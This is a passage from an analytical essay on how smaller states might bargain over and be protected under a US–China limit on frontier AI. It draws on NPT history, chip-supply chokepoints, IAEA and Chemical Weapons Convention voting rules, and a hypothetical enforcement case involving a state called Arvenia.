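Libya had even less to surrender than Ukraine. Much of its uranium enrichment equipment was still in crates on 19 December 2003, when Muammar Gaddafi's government announced, after secret talks with Britain and the United States, that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. In his own announcement, President George W. Bush said that leaders who abandoned such weapons would find "an open path to better relations" with the United States, but he did not promise to defend Gaddafi or refrain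 from attacking him.

Relations did improve. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. Then, in February 2011, Gaddafi used his army against an uprising. The next month, Security Council Resolution 1973 authorised force to protect civilians, and a NATO-led air campaign helped the rebels overthrow him. Rebels killed him in October.

Bush had never promised Gaddafi protection. Gaddafi's unfinished programme could not have deterred NATO, although nobody knows what he might have built by 2011. But other governments noticed that NATO attacked Libya after it had disarmed. North Korea's foreign ministry said that the United States had coaxed Libya into disarming and then attacked it. A government in Arvenia's position would want to know whether an assurance covered only disputes over AI or also applied if the enforcing powers turned against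 it for another reason.

### Would an alliance be better?

An alliance is usually a stronger promise. Under Article 5 of the NATO treaty, an armed attack on one member in Europe or North America counts as an attack on all. Each member must help by taking "such action as it deems necessary", which may include armed force. That wording leaves members a lot of discretion, but they also train together and station troops in one another's countries. British soldiers are stationed in Estonia, for example, so an invader would probably have to fight them on the first day.

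Russia has invaded Georgia and Ukraine, which NATO said in 2008 would one day become members, but it has not invaded a NATO member. This doesn't prove that Article 5 is the reason. Finland and Sweden evidently thought the guarantee mattered, because both ended long-standing policies of military non-alignment to join NATO after 2022.

Alliances can end, however. The United States had a defence treaty with Taiwan from 1955, but gave the required year's notice when it recognised Beijing, and the treaty ended at the start of 1980. A limit on AI might have to last longer than that treaty did.

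An American guarantee might protect a policed state against another policed state or a Chinese client. It would be worth much less against China itself, because the United States would have to risk a war with the partner it needed to enforce the limit. If the threat came from the United States, the policed state would have to look to China for protection.

An assurance about AI would also be harder to check than one about nuclear weapons. A nuclear explosion is impossible to miss, but an AI system might help Corland choose targets or break into Arvenia's power grid without leaving evidence of who supplied it. Corland's patron could break a promise never to use advanced AI against Arvenia without leaving Arvenia any evidence to present to the Security Council.

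## What bargaining power do smaller states have?

A government that doubts the enforcing powers' promises can try to change the terms before it signs. Arvenia has little to bargain with except its own restraint. But some smaller states make things that the American and Chinese AI industries need, and others have large markets, cheap electricity or a vote at the UN. Their bargaining value depends mostly on whether a state can withhold them without suffering more than its target does.

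### Chokepoints

The Netherlands' bargaining power comes from its lithography machines, Taiwan's from its processors and South Korea's from its memory chips. Japan has bargaining power too, because its companies make most of the light-sensitive chemicals used to print advanced chips. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply chains and industrial policy, points out that a state with a near-monopoly of this kind exerts power by withholding an export licence, not by raising the price. The seller also learns who is buying, which would help anyone looking for hidden chip factories.

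Market share exaggerates this power, though. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) argues that the power also depends on buyers' stockpiles, how hard it is to switch suppliers and how long it takes to build a replacement. In July 2019 Japan tightened controls on exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea during a dispute over wartime forced labour. South Korean factories kept running while their owners found other suppliers or began production at home. By the time Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023, its exporters had lost much of the South Korean market for one of the chemicals, hydrogen fluoride.

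China did better in 2025. It restricted exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for magnets, and in November, as part of a truce, Washington suspended for a year a new export rule on the subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. But unlike the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, China does not depend on American protection.

### Who can veto a Dutch machine?

ASML cannot export an extreme ultraviolet machine without a Dutch licence. It also cannot build one without mirrors from the German company Zeiss and a light source from its own subsidiary in San Diego. The Dutch, German and US governments could therefore each stop a sale.

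| Government | What it could block | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Export of complete machines, and spare parts for old ones | Needs German and American parts, and American protection |
| Germany | Mirrors from Zeiss | Would hurt Zeiss and a close ally |
| United States | The light source, and foreign sales that fall under its export rules | American chipmakers need the machines |
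| Taiwan and South Korea | The output of machines already in their factories | Rely on the United States for defence |

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell one of these machines to a Chinese customer. Reuters reported in 2020 that American officials had looked for a way to block the sale under US law, but the machine contained too few American parts. So they lobbied the Dutch, and showed Prime Minister Mark Rutte an intelligence report when he visited the White House in July 2019. The licence had run out by then, and the Dutch government did not renew it.

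The dispute then moved to older machines. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said in November 2022 that her country would not simply copy American controls. Four months later she announced Dutch controls on the more advanced machines of the previous generation. In October 2023 Washington extended its rules to two models that the Dutch had left out, and dropped the minimum share of American parts a machine had to contain for the rules to apply. The Netherlands began requiring Dutch licences for those models in 2024. This returned the decision on exports to The Hague, though Washington had largely made it already.

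The Dutch had their own security worries, so American pressure may not explain every step. Still, China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024, and the company had argued against tighter controls.

Using the chokepoint against the United States would be harder. If the Dutch refused to sell new machines to American chipmakers or their suppliers, the machines already installed would keep working. Computing power would grow more slowly, but no one's next training run would be stopped. Withholding spare parts and engineers would take effect sooner. But the United States could respond by withholding the light source, and the Netherlands also relies on American aircraft and intelligence.

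China can retaliate too. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. Within days Beijing blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. Carmakers warned that they would run out of parts, and the Dutch suspended their order in November.

### Electricity, markets and rival patrons

A country that hosts a data centre can inspect it or cut off its power. This gives the country strong leverage during a training run but little beforehand, when the owner can still build elsewhere. That leverage is also limited because much of the industry is in the United States, which had about three-quarters of the computing power in Epoch AI's 2025 count of known AI supercomputers. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* roughly pairs Norway's hydropower with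 Britain's AI researchers, but neither country hosts enough of the world's frontier training to delay it.

The European Union can more plausibly claim leverage because every large AI company wants to sell there. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine the makers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover and order a model off the European market. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, thinks these powers are more useful than a treaty. He says in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years to negotiate, while existing European law and American anti-hacking laws could make companies liable now.

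He is right about the speed, but the AI Act mainly applies to models that companies put on the market in Europe. An American laboratory that used a dangerous system only for its own research could largely escape the law, and such projects are what most worry the people who want a limit. Europe would also have to withstand American pressure. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax two days later.

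A smaller state can sometimes play one patron off against another. Egypt did so in the 1950s, when the United States withdrew its offer to finance the Aswan High Dam and the Soviet Union financed it instead. The Emirates might try something similar with Chinese chips once China has enough to export. But this only works while the patrons compete for clients. If the United States and China agreed to enforce a limit together, they would remove one of other states' main sources of leverage over the terms.

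### What the non-nuclear states won

The best evidence about bargaining over a one-sided limit comes from the NPT. The first US and Soviet drafts, produced separately in 1965, had no article on nuclear disarmament. That November the UN General Assembly resolved that the treaty should contain "an acceptable balance" of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear states. Eight non-aligned countries, including India, Mexico, Sweden and Egypt, had seats at the negotiations in Geneva and used the resolution to press for changes.

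By August 1967 the superpowers had added a right to civilian nuclear technology to their draft of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the draft mentioned disarmament only in the preamble, and the treaty was to last indefinitely. Mexico proposed an article requiring nuclear states to pursue disarmament talks. In January 1968 the superpowers accepted a version of this as Article VI, and Sweden got them to add that measures to end the arms race should come "at an early date". Mexico also helped strengthen the promise of civilian technology. Italy objected to the unlimited term, and the superpowers settled on 25 years, after which the members would decide whether to extend the treaty.

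The non-nuclear states did not get a timetable for disarmament, a ban on nuclear testing or a halt to the production of material for bombs. The treaty also did not require the nuclear states to accept inspections or give security assurances. The superpowers accepted Article VI partly because it obliged them to negotiate without committing them to a particular result.

The United States and the Soviet Union made concessions when negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because they needed particular countries to sign. Sweden had done serious research on building a bomb, and West Germany, Japan and India could probably have built one. Without such countries, the treaty would have done little to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. For AI, the equivalents would be countries with large data centres and good laboratories. A country with neither can still vote, but the enforcing powers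 have less reason to make concessions for its consent.

### Did the nuclear powers keep their promises?

The limited term gave the non-nuclear states a second chance to bargain. At the conference in New York in April and May 1995, the nuclear states wanted to make the treaty permanent. Indonesia and other non-aligned countries preferred a series of fixed terms, which would have let them threaten to end the treaty if disarmament stalled. Canada collected more than 100 sponsors for an indefinite extension, so the nuclear states had the votes, but they wanted to avoid a split.

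In 1995, South Africa, which had recently dismantled its own bombs, suggested attaching a set of principles to the indefinite extension of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members adopted the extension without a vote, along with commitments to finish a test-ban treaty by 1996, start talks on banning the production of bomb material, and pursue cuts in nuclear arsenals. A separate resolution, which Arab states had insisted on, called for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

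Countries finished the test-ban treaty in time, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999 and it has never entered into force. There is still no treaty on bomb material and no Middle Eastern zone. The world's stock of nuclear warheads kept rising for almost two decades after the NPT opened for signature, reaching about 70,000 in 1986, and has since fallen to roughly 12,000. The end of the Cold War probably did more to bring about that reduction than Article VI did. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026, and China is building more.

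The promise to share civilian nuclear technology has been kept better. Dozens of countries use nuclear medicine and power with help from abroad. But the main exporting countries have refused to sell enrichment equipment to many NPT members, while they exempted India from their trade restrictions even though it had not joined the treaty.

Non-nuclear states lost much of their bargaining power in 1995, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty was extended indefinitely and the superpowers no longer needed their votes to keep it from lapsing. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a new treaty banning nuclear weapons altogether, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

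### The Call for Control

On 21 September 2026, Norway and Finland tried to put the interests of smaller states on the agenda three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Washington. The official text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory tests before they release a model and independent evaluation by experts with enough access.
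2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The Call's signatories did not ask for a halt or say which capabilities should count as a threshold. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the Call is not binding.

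Reports differ on who signed. The official page lists 22 people representing 20 countries and the European Commission, with both the president and prime minister signing for Finland. The countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* describes Singapore as the only Asian signatory, but the Emirates, Bahrain and Kazakhstan are also in Asia.

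The Call remained open to other leaders. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported that 21 countries and the Commission had signed, but that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not.

The first signatories hold an important part of the chip supply chain, because the Netherlands and Germany could together stop production of ASML's most advanced machines. But Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were missing from the official list, and several signatories are drawing closer to Washington. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that Australia, Singapore and the Emirates also signed the Pax Silica declaration in November, and that Germany, the Netherlands and the Commission are expected to follow. They may see no conflict between the two texts, since one concerns safety and the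 other supply. But a government that has just secured access to American technology will be reluctant to risk it over an international institution.

On 9 November, France organised its own effort, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as signatories. The British and Japanese leaders and the US Treasury secretary took part in the video meeting, but their countries are not on the list.

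The new element was the participation of seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, which promised to disclose known risks and provide ways of shutting models down. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA criticized it for lacking enforcement power.

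### The case for acting together

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, made the general argument for such coalitions at Davos on 20 January 2026, while Trump was threatening tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his attempt to acquire Greenland. Carney said that a country negotiating alone with a dominant power negotiates from weakness and competes with others to be the most accommodating. He said middle powers should act together because "if you're not at the table, you're on the menu." He wanted different coalitions for different problems. On AI, he wanted like-minded democracies to cooperate so they would not have to choose between great powers and giant technology companies.

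Trump withdrew the tariff threat the next day, after talks with NATO's secretary general. European governments' preparations to retaliate together may have helped, but falling markets and opposition in Congress may have mattered as much.

India's wariness of a US–China duopoly over AI reflects its older objection to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the Indian prime minister, defended the country's 1998 nuclear tests by calling the NPT system "nuclear apartheid". The Indian argument about AI is similar: the two leading countries would write the rules for a technology that India needs for its own development, and would lock in their lead. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that governance also had to mean access for the Global South, where computing power, talent and data were scarcest.

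This is a good argument against a one-sided limit but a less convincing one against a symmetric limit, since India would be among the victims if an American or Chinese system escaped control. India also has interests that other developing countries don't share. It eventually obtained a special place in the nuclear order, and it might accept an AI concert that offered it a seat but excluded Kenya.

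Middle powers could also try to make themselves harder to coerce. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for "sovereign AI" strategies, which would let countries develop and use AI in line with their own interests. Siyi Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, prefers small partnerships in which each country contributes what it does well, because she thinks full independence is unattainable. Forethought, a research organisation, doubts that middle powers could catch up with the most advanced American AI and suggests investing in factories, robots and semiconductors, which powerful AI would need. These strategies could improve middle powers' bargaining position, but none would stop a superpower from building superintelligence.

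### Could middle powers force a limit on the superpowers?

Alex Amadori, Gabriel Alfour, Andrea Miotti and Eva Behrens, of the AI company Conjecture and the campaign group ControlAI, argued in 2025 that they could. They start from the premise that a middle power has no good outcome in a race to superintelligence. If it backs the superpower that wins, it has to hope that the winner will respect its sovereignty, a bet they call the "Vassal's Wager". The bet also fails if the winner loses control of its system.

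One proposal is for middle powers to start limiting AI without waiting for Washington or Beijing. A group of countries would first agree not to build superintelligence and to let one another check that they comply. They would then restrict trade with countries that refused to join, especially in the materials and equipment for AI. Each new member would enlarge the group's market and make exclusion from it more costly, which should attract others.

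Once the group was big enough, it would apply the same pressure to the superpowers. A superpower that continued would face trade restrictions and eventually the threat of sabotage or force. If it stopped and joined, its rival would face the same pressure, so neither would have to stop alone.

In theory, the members could have considerable bargaining power. The European Union, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia together have a larger economy than the United States. With Taiwan, they would control most of the supply chain for advanced chips, and Britain and France have nuclear weapons. The plan also avoids the main problem with MIRI's draft, which cannot take effect until the two countries least willing to accept a limit have agreed to one.

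But each member would have an incentive to let the others take the risk. Suppose ten countries are considering an embargo. Success would be worth 10 units to each, and each participant would lose 4 units to American retaliation. Each country that joins raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points. If all ten join, the embargo works and each is 6 units better off. But a country deciding alone would expect to gain 1 unit by joining and lose 4, so it stays out, and the others do the same.

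The coalition could penalise members that left, but the penalty would have to exceed 3 units, and countries already suffering from American tariffs would have to impose it. The Netherlands might add 50 points by itself, enough to justify the cost of 4. Washington would know this and aim its retaliation at the Netherlands.

The United States could put pressure on the coalition's members one at a time. It could offer South Korea a tariff exemption, threaten to withdraw troops from Germany, and remind Japan that it relies on American defense against China. The countries with the strongest chokepoints are also among those most dependent on American protection, which the coalition could not quickly replace. Taiwan, for example, would find it very hard to join an embargo against its main arms supplier.

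Anton Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, credits the plan with an honest account of what it would take, including threats to an ally's digital infrastructure, but he doesn't think it would work. He sees no way an American government would let another country dictate its AI policy, because defying foreigners would be an easy political win at home and the technology is too strategically important. His objection is strongest against open threats. An American public already frightened of AI might react differently if allies asked for a limit that many voters also wanted.

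The landmine precedent is also discouraging. Canada and Norway led the negotiation of a treaty banning anti-personnel mines in 1997, without the United States, Russia or China. More than 160 countries joined, and some countries that did not join also stopped exporting mines. But those three powers never signed. Finland, Estonia and Latvia left the treaty after Russia invaded Ukraine, because they decided that they needed mines again. Finland, Estonia and Latvia have now signed the Call for Control. A coalition against superintelligence would ask them to take a much greater risk by opposing the United States, which protects them from Russia.

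The same middle powers would have more bargaining power if Washington and Beijing had already decided they wanted a limit. The two would then need Dutch and Taiwanese cooperation to track chip production, and neither could easily punish a partner for asking for a vote in return. Mexico and Sweden were in that position in January 1968, when the United States and the Soviet Union accepted Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to save the treaty, which both wanted.

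## Which rules could protect smaller states without disabling enforcement?

If the United States and China ever want a limit on AI enough to bargain over it, smaller states will have to decide what to ask for. A veto for every country would protect them all but make enforcement impossible. The two powers could enforce the limit quickly if no rules constrained them, but other states would then have no protection. Most of the rules worth asking for make enforcement slightly slower, less secret or less subject to great-power control in return for fewer mistakes and abuses.

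### Should great powers have special rights?

Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar of international relations, defended inequality between states in *The Anarchical Society* (1977). He thought a great power was a strong state that other states recognise as having special rights, such as a say in any question that affects world peace, and special duties, such as keeping its own quarrels from becoming a general war. In his view, order is easier to keep when a few states are much stronger than the rest, because they can settle disputes that equals might fight over. On this argument, the United States and China should police AI, so long as they also restrain themselves, because nobody else could.

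Bull knew that nobody can make a great power do its duty. In 1980 he complained that the United States and the Soviet Union were no longer behaving like responsible managers. He also thought that if great powers spelled out all their privileges, they would provoke more resentment than the system could withstand.

The opposing principle, sovereign equality, gives every state the same legal standing whatever its size. Article 2 of the UN Charter adopts it. India appealed to the same idea in 1956, when 12 governments were drafting the rules of the IAEA. India's delegate warned that if a few industrial countries dominated the agency's board, they would create "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it (quoted in Mayhew 2026, *A Long and Tiresome Journey*).

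In *Great Powers and Outlaw States* (2004), the international lawyer Gerry Simpson describes a middle ground he calls "legalised hegemony", in which great powers have special rights that are written into law and that other states accept. He also distinguishes three ways states can be equal: before a court, in making the rules that bind them, and in their right to exist and govern themselves. The UN Charter keeps equality before a court but weakens equality in making rules, since five states have a veto in the Security Council.

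This distinction lets a government like Arvenia's accept a smaller vote than China's without accepting that China may bomb it. Writing a privilege into law can also limit it. The Charter, for example, gives the five permanent members a veto but no general right to attack anyone. The MIRI draft's two-member council and protective actions would reduce both the second and third kinds of equality.

### How earlier agreements divided the votes

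Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed the boldest rule on 14 June 1946. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear plant in the world, including American ones, and license the rest. No state could use a veto to protect a violator from punishment, mainly because Baruch thought enforcement had to be fast. In his speech, reproduced in full in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he warned that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, and that "the bomb does not wait upon debate."

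The plan would eventually have bound the great powers as tightly as everyone else, but its timetable favored the United States, which would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union would therefore have had to open its territory to inspectors while the United States was still the only nuclear power.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, rejected the plan that July. According to a press report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, he called any weakening of the veto dangerous and perhaps fatal. The commission approved a report based on the plan on 30 December by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. *Australian Delegation United Nations to Department of External Affairs* (1946), a cable home from that day's meeting, lists Gromyko's three objections: the report did not place the control system clearly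 under the Security Council, its veto rules amounted to rewriting the Charter, and a ban on the weapons should have come first.

The vote itself showed why he was worried. Without a veto, the Soviet Union would have had to accept the judgement of bodies in which the United States could usually win a majority. China would have the same worry about an AI council full of American allies.

But a softer rule on punishment probably would not have saved the Baruch Plan. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. OSTI's *International Control*, an official American history, adds that the Soviet Union kept developing its own bomb throughout the talks.

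The two sides came closer on inspections. Molotov told the UN in December 1946 that the veto would not apply to inspectors' daily work. The commission also held in its report, quoted in a New Zealand parliamentary paper, that no government should be allowed to obstruct inspection with a veto. A great power may therefore be more willing to give up its veto over fact-finding than over punishment.

The IAEA's founders gave the advanced nuclear states reserved seats on its Board of Governors but no veto. Under the IAEA's Statute, the outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology. If any of eight world regions has no member among those ten, the Board also designates the most advanced member from that region. There are currently 13 designated members. The General Conference, in which every member state has a vote, elects another 22 for two-year terms, with a fixed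 number for most regions.

Each of the Board's 35 members has one vote. The budget needs a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, but a finding that a country has broken its obligations needs only a simple majority. Two-thirds of the Board, or 24 members, must be present. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions, although Russia and China, both permanent members of the Security Council, voted against. Israel attacked Iran the next day, which the Board had not authorised and could not prevent.

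Smaller states have struggled to increase their share of the seats since then. In 1999 the General Conference approved a larger Board, but two-thirds of all members must ratify the change. Mayhew counts 68 ratifications by 2025. By then the number needed had risen to 120, from 96 in 2007, because the agency kept gaining members. Kazakhstan could not stand for election without belonging to a regional group, and it spent three decades trying to join one.

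In the early 1960s, after African candidates had repeatedly failed to win election, the Board invited Ghana and Tunisia to attend without a vote. A few members called this "second-class membership". The MIRI draft offers smaller states much the same status. Smaller states that want votes should have them written into the text before they sign.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, makes inspections hard to block. The treaty's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* lets any member state demand a challenge inspection of any site in any other member state. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.

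A state would need 31 of the Council's 41 members to vote in its favour to keep inspectors out, whereas the United States or China would need only its own vote under the MIRI draft.

The accused state also has some protection. It may shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, and the Council can consider making a state that abuses the process pay towards the inspection. But no member is known to have requested a challenge inspection in more than 25 years, so nobody can say how well the rule works. Governments may hold back because they fear a retaliatory request, or that a fruitless search would clear a state that is cheating.

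When the Security Council endorsed the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2015, it reversed the usual effect of the veto. If a participant complained of serious non-compliance, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to bring the sanctions back, but not to block them. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China refused to recognise them, although both had voted for the rule in 2015. This suggests that great powers will sometimes give up their veto in one carefully defined case, though they may regret it later.

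### What each protection would cost

Only equal limits on the enforcing powers address the two main dangers of a one-sided limit: a disaster in an exempt laboratory and a widening military gap. Equal limits would not slow enforcement, but they would require Washington and Beijing to admit foreign inspectors to their own laboratories. Smaller states should also check when the limits take effect for each side, because limits that eventually become equal can still leave one side ahead for years, as the Baruch Plan showed.

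Seats on the council would give smaller states a say before a decision is made, when it is easiest to correct. They would also cause some delay, reduce the great powers' control, and add governments that could leak intelligence. The great powers might accept seats for chipmaking countries more readily than seats for everyone. The IAEA's first Board reserved places for uranium producers, and Belgium argued that the agency could not exist without them. The Netherlands and South Korea could make the same argument about chips. But most of Belgium's uranium came from its colony, the Congo, which had no seat. The institution that the Call for Control asks states to explore would also need elected seats to represent countries that supply nothing essential.

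Requiring an independent panel to find a breach before any state uses force would guard against bad or self-serving intelligence. The panel would need its own inspectors and a rule, like the one for IAEA staff, against taking instructions from governments. Its work would take time, and intelligence agencies would have to show it evidence they would rather keep secret. States could also ignore its findings. On 7 March 2003, the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq, and the invasion began less than two weeks later. The finding did not protect Iraq, but it made the attackers' claims harder to defend.

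A rule requiring compensation for mistaken action would not slow enforcement, because payment comes afterwards. It would repair some of the damage and might make the powers more careful. At present, payment depends heavily on who the victim is. In August 1998, American missiles destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan that the United States linked to chemical weapons. The evidence later looked weak, but the United States paid the owner nothing. Nine months later, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The United States called the bombing a mistake and paid $28 million to China for the building and $4.5 million to the injured and the bereaved.

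To avoid that difference, the enforcing powers could pay into a fund in advance and let independent judges decide claims. At 2025 prices, Arvenia's 12,000 chips would cost about $375 million to replace. A superpower could easily afford this, so the fund would do more to help the victim than to deter an attack. Arvenia would also need a right to buy replacement chips, because the money would be of little use if an embargo blocked the purchase.

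Guaranteed access to computing addresses the risks of dependence, such as the sudden loss of Anthropic's models in June 2026. One model is the reserve of reactor fuel that the IAEA has kept in Kazakhstan since 2019 for countries that lose their normal supply and cannot buy elsewhere. The agency's experience with voluntary supply is a warning. Its Statute lets members put nuclear material at the agency's disposal for other members to use but does not require them to, and most suppliers have preferred to deal directly with their customers.

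A computing reserve could consist of data centres in several smaller states, with copies of permitted models and inspectors on site. It would not affect the speed of enforcement. Users would have to trust the operators with their data, and the enforcing powers might refuse because they would lose a means of pressure.

Security assurances address invasion and coercion. Even Baruch, who was thinking partly of the United States, thought that a country giving up powerful weapons needed "a guarantee of safety". A promise to defend Arvenia would be expensive and hard to believe, for the reasons Ukraine's experience suggests.

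A narrower promise might be easier to get. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of the sites every January since 1992. Neither is known to have attacked a listed site, although they have fought since. The enforcing powers could promise not to attack a registered data centre while inspectors had full access to it. That would make it safer for Arvenia to say where its chips were. The powers would give up very little, since they could still act if Arvenia expelled the inspectors.

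Expiry dates stop a temporary sacrifice from becoming permanent, and they make the great powers seek consent again. The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies uses one for emergencies. The agency's head could change a computation threshold at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. An expiry date for the whole limit is riskier, because governments might stockpile chips as it approached, and a superpower could wait for it. It might be better to keep the limit permanent but let the coalition's enforcement powers lapse every five years unless a majority of the policed states renewed them. The vote would have to come well before the deadline, because violators would watch for a gap in enforcement.

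### A training run with 30 days left

Arvenia, a hypothetical state, has joined an agreement that includes remote switches on its chips. Monitors at its data centre detect power use that looks like AI training. Arvenia says it is using the chips to forecast the weather. American intelligence agencies say a forbidden training run has just begun and will finish in 30 days. If they are right, the run will use about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 12 times the legal maximum.

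We assume that if Arvenia resists an order to stop, the coalition needs a week to override it, so the coalition must decide by day 23. We also assume that 60 out of every 100 alarms like this one are real.

A council of only the United States and China could decide on day 2 and have the chips shut off by day 9. But it would be acting on the original intelligence, so in 100 such cases it would shut down 40 innocent projects. Neither country would have much reason to investigate further. If Arvenia is a Chinese client, the more likely failure is that China would veto the shutdown on day 2, whatever the evidence, and the run would finish on day 30.

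The decision could instead go to a council of 15 with ten elected members, as in the earlier draft treaty. Eight votes would be enough if everyone attended. If members had a week to consult their governments, the council would decide on day 7 and the chips would be off by day 14. China could not block the decision alone, but six members could block it by staying away, because the draft requires ten to be present.

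A majority vote would remove the single veto but do little to prevent errors. Although the elected members might ask better questions, few would have their own spies or satellites. They could also come under pressure. The United States cut about $70 million in aid to Yemen after it voted in the Security Council against authorising war with Iraq in November 1990.

Under the third arrangement, a technical panel inspects first. At the pace the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, inspectors might wait five days for full access and then spend three and a half days on site. If the report then took three days and the council's vote took two, the decision would come on day 14, and the chips would be off by day 21. If Arvenia delayed the inspectors by ten days, it could finish the run.

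Suppose the panel is right 90 percent of the time, whether or not there is a violation. It would catch 54 of the 60 forbidden runs and clear 36 of the 40 innocent projects, wrongly condemning the other four. Compared with acting on every alarm, using the panel would spare those 36 projects but let six forbidden runs continue. That is better unless missing a forbidden run is more than six times as bad as stopping an innocent project.

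People who fear extinction will say it is far more than six times as bad. That is doubtful today for a run smaller than GPT-4's, but better training methods could make it true later. Much also depends on what the coalition does to the innocent, because switching off a weather centre for two weeks does little harm compared with bombing it.

The council could therefore pause the chips on day 1 and investigate afterwards. If the panel cleared Arvenia on day 12, the country would have lost 11 days of computing, worth about $6.3 million at a rental price of $2 per chip per hour. The compensation fund could easily pay that. If Arvenia were guilty, it would gain nothing by stalling. The pause could expire after 14 days unless the panel found a violation, so that a hostile power could not keep Arvenia's hospitals offline with one accusation after another.

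A veto on day 14 could still undo all this, so the agreement could borrow the voting rule for challenge inspections. After a finding of breach, the chips would stay off unless three-quarters of the council, or at least 12 of its 15 members, voted to release them. Using force would require a separate vote in favour and, except in genuine self-defence, the Security Council's authority. The United States and China would give up control over pauses but keep their vetoes over force in the Security Council.

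These rules would work only on countries that had joined. Belmar has no remote switches and has not agreed to admit inspectors. A panel could still examine the intelligence on its data centre, but the panel would make more mistakes, and Belmar could refuse a request to pause.

The table compares these arrangements with Baruch's, assuming that the limit itself binds everyone equally.

| Arrangement | Effectiveness | Great-power consent | Protection of policed states |
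|---|---|---|---|
| Two-power council | Fastest when both agree, but either can shelter itself or a client | Most likely | Weakest, with no vote and no outside check on evidence |
| Council with elected members, deciding by majority | Fairly fast, with no single veto, but absent members can block it | Unlikely, because others could outvote both powers | Some, though members may depend on the powers' intelligence |
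| Technical panel, then a council vote | Too slow for runs shorter than about three weeks | More likely if the powers keep a veto over the result | Good against mistakes, less so against a council that ignores the panel |
| Immediate pause, then a panel whose finding only three-quarters of the council can overturn | Fast against members, weak against outsiders | Difficult, but easier if the powers keep their vetoes over force | Strongest, if pauses expire and a fund pays for errors |
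| International authority with no veto over punishment, as Baruch proposed | Strong on paper, including against great powers | The Soviet Union refused it in 1946 | Good, unless one bloc controls the majority |
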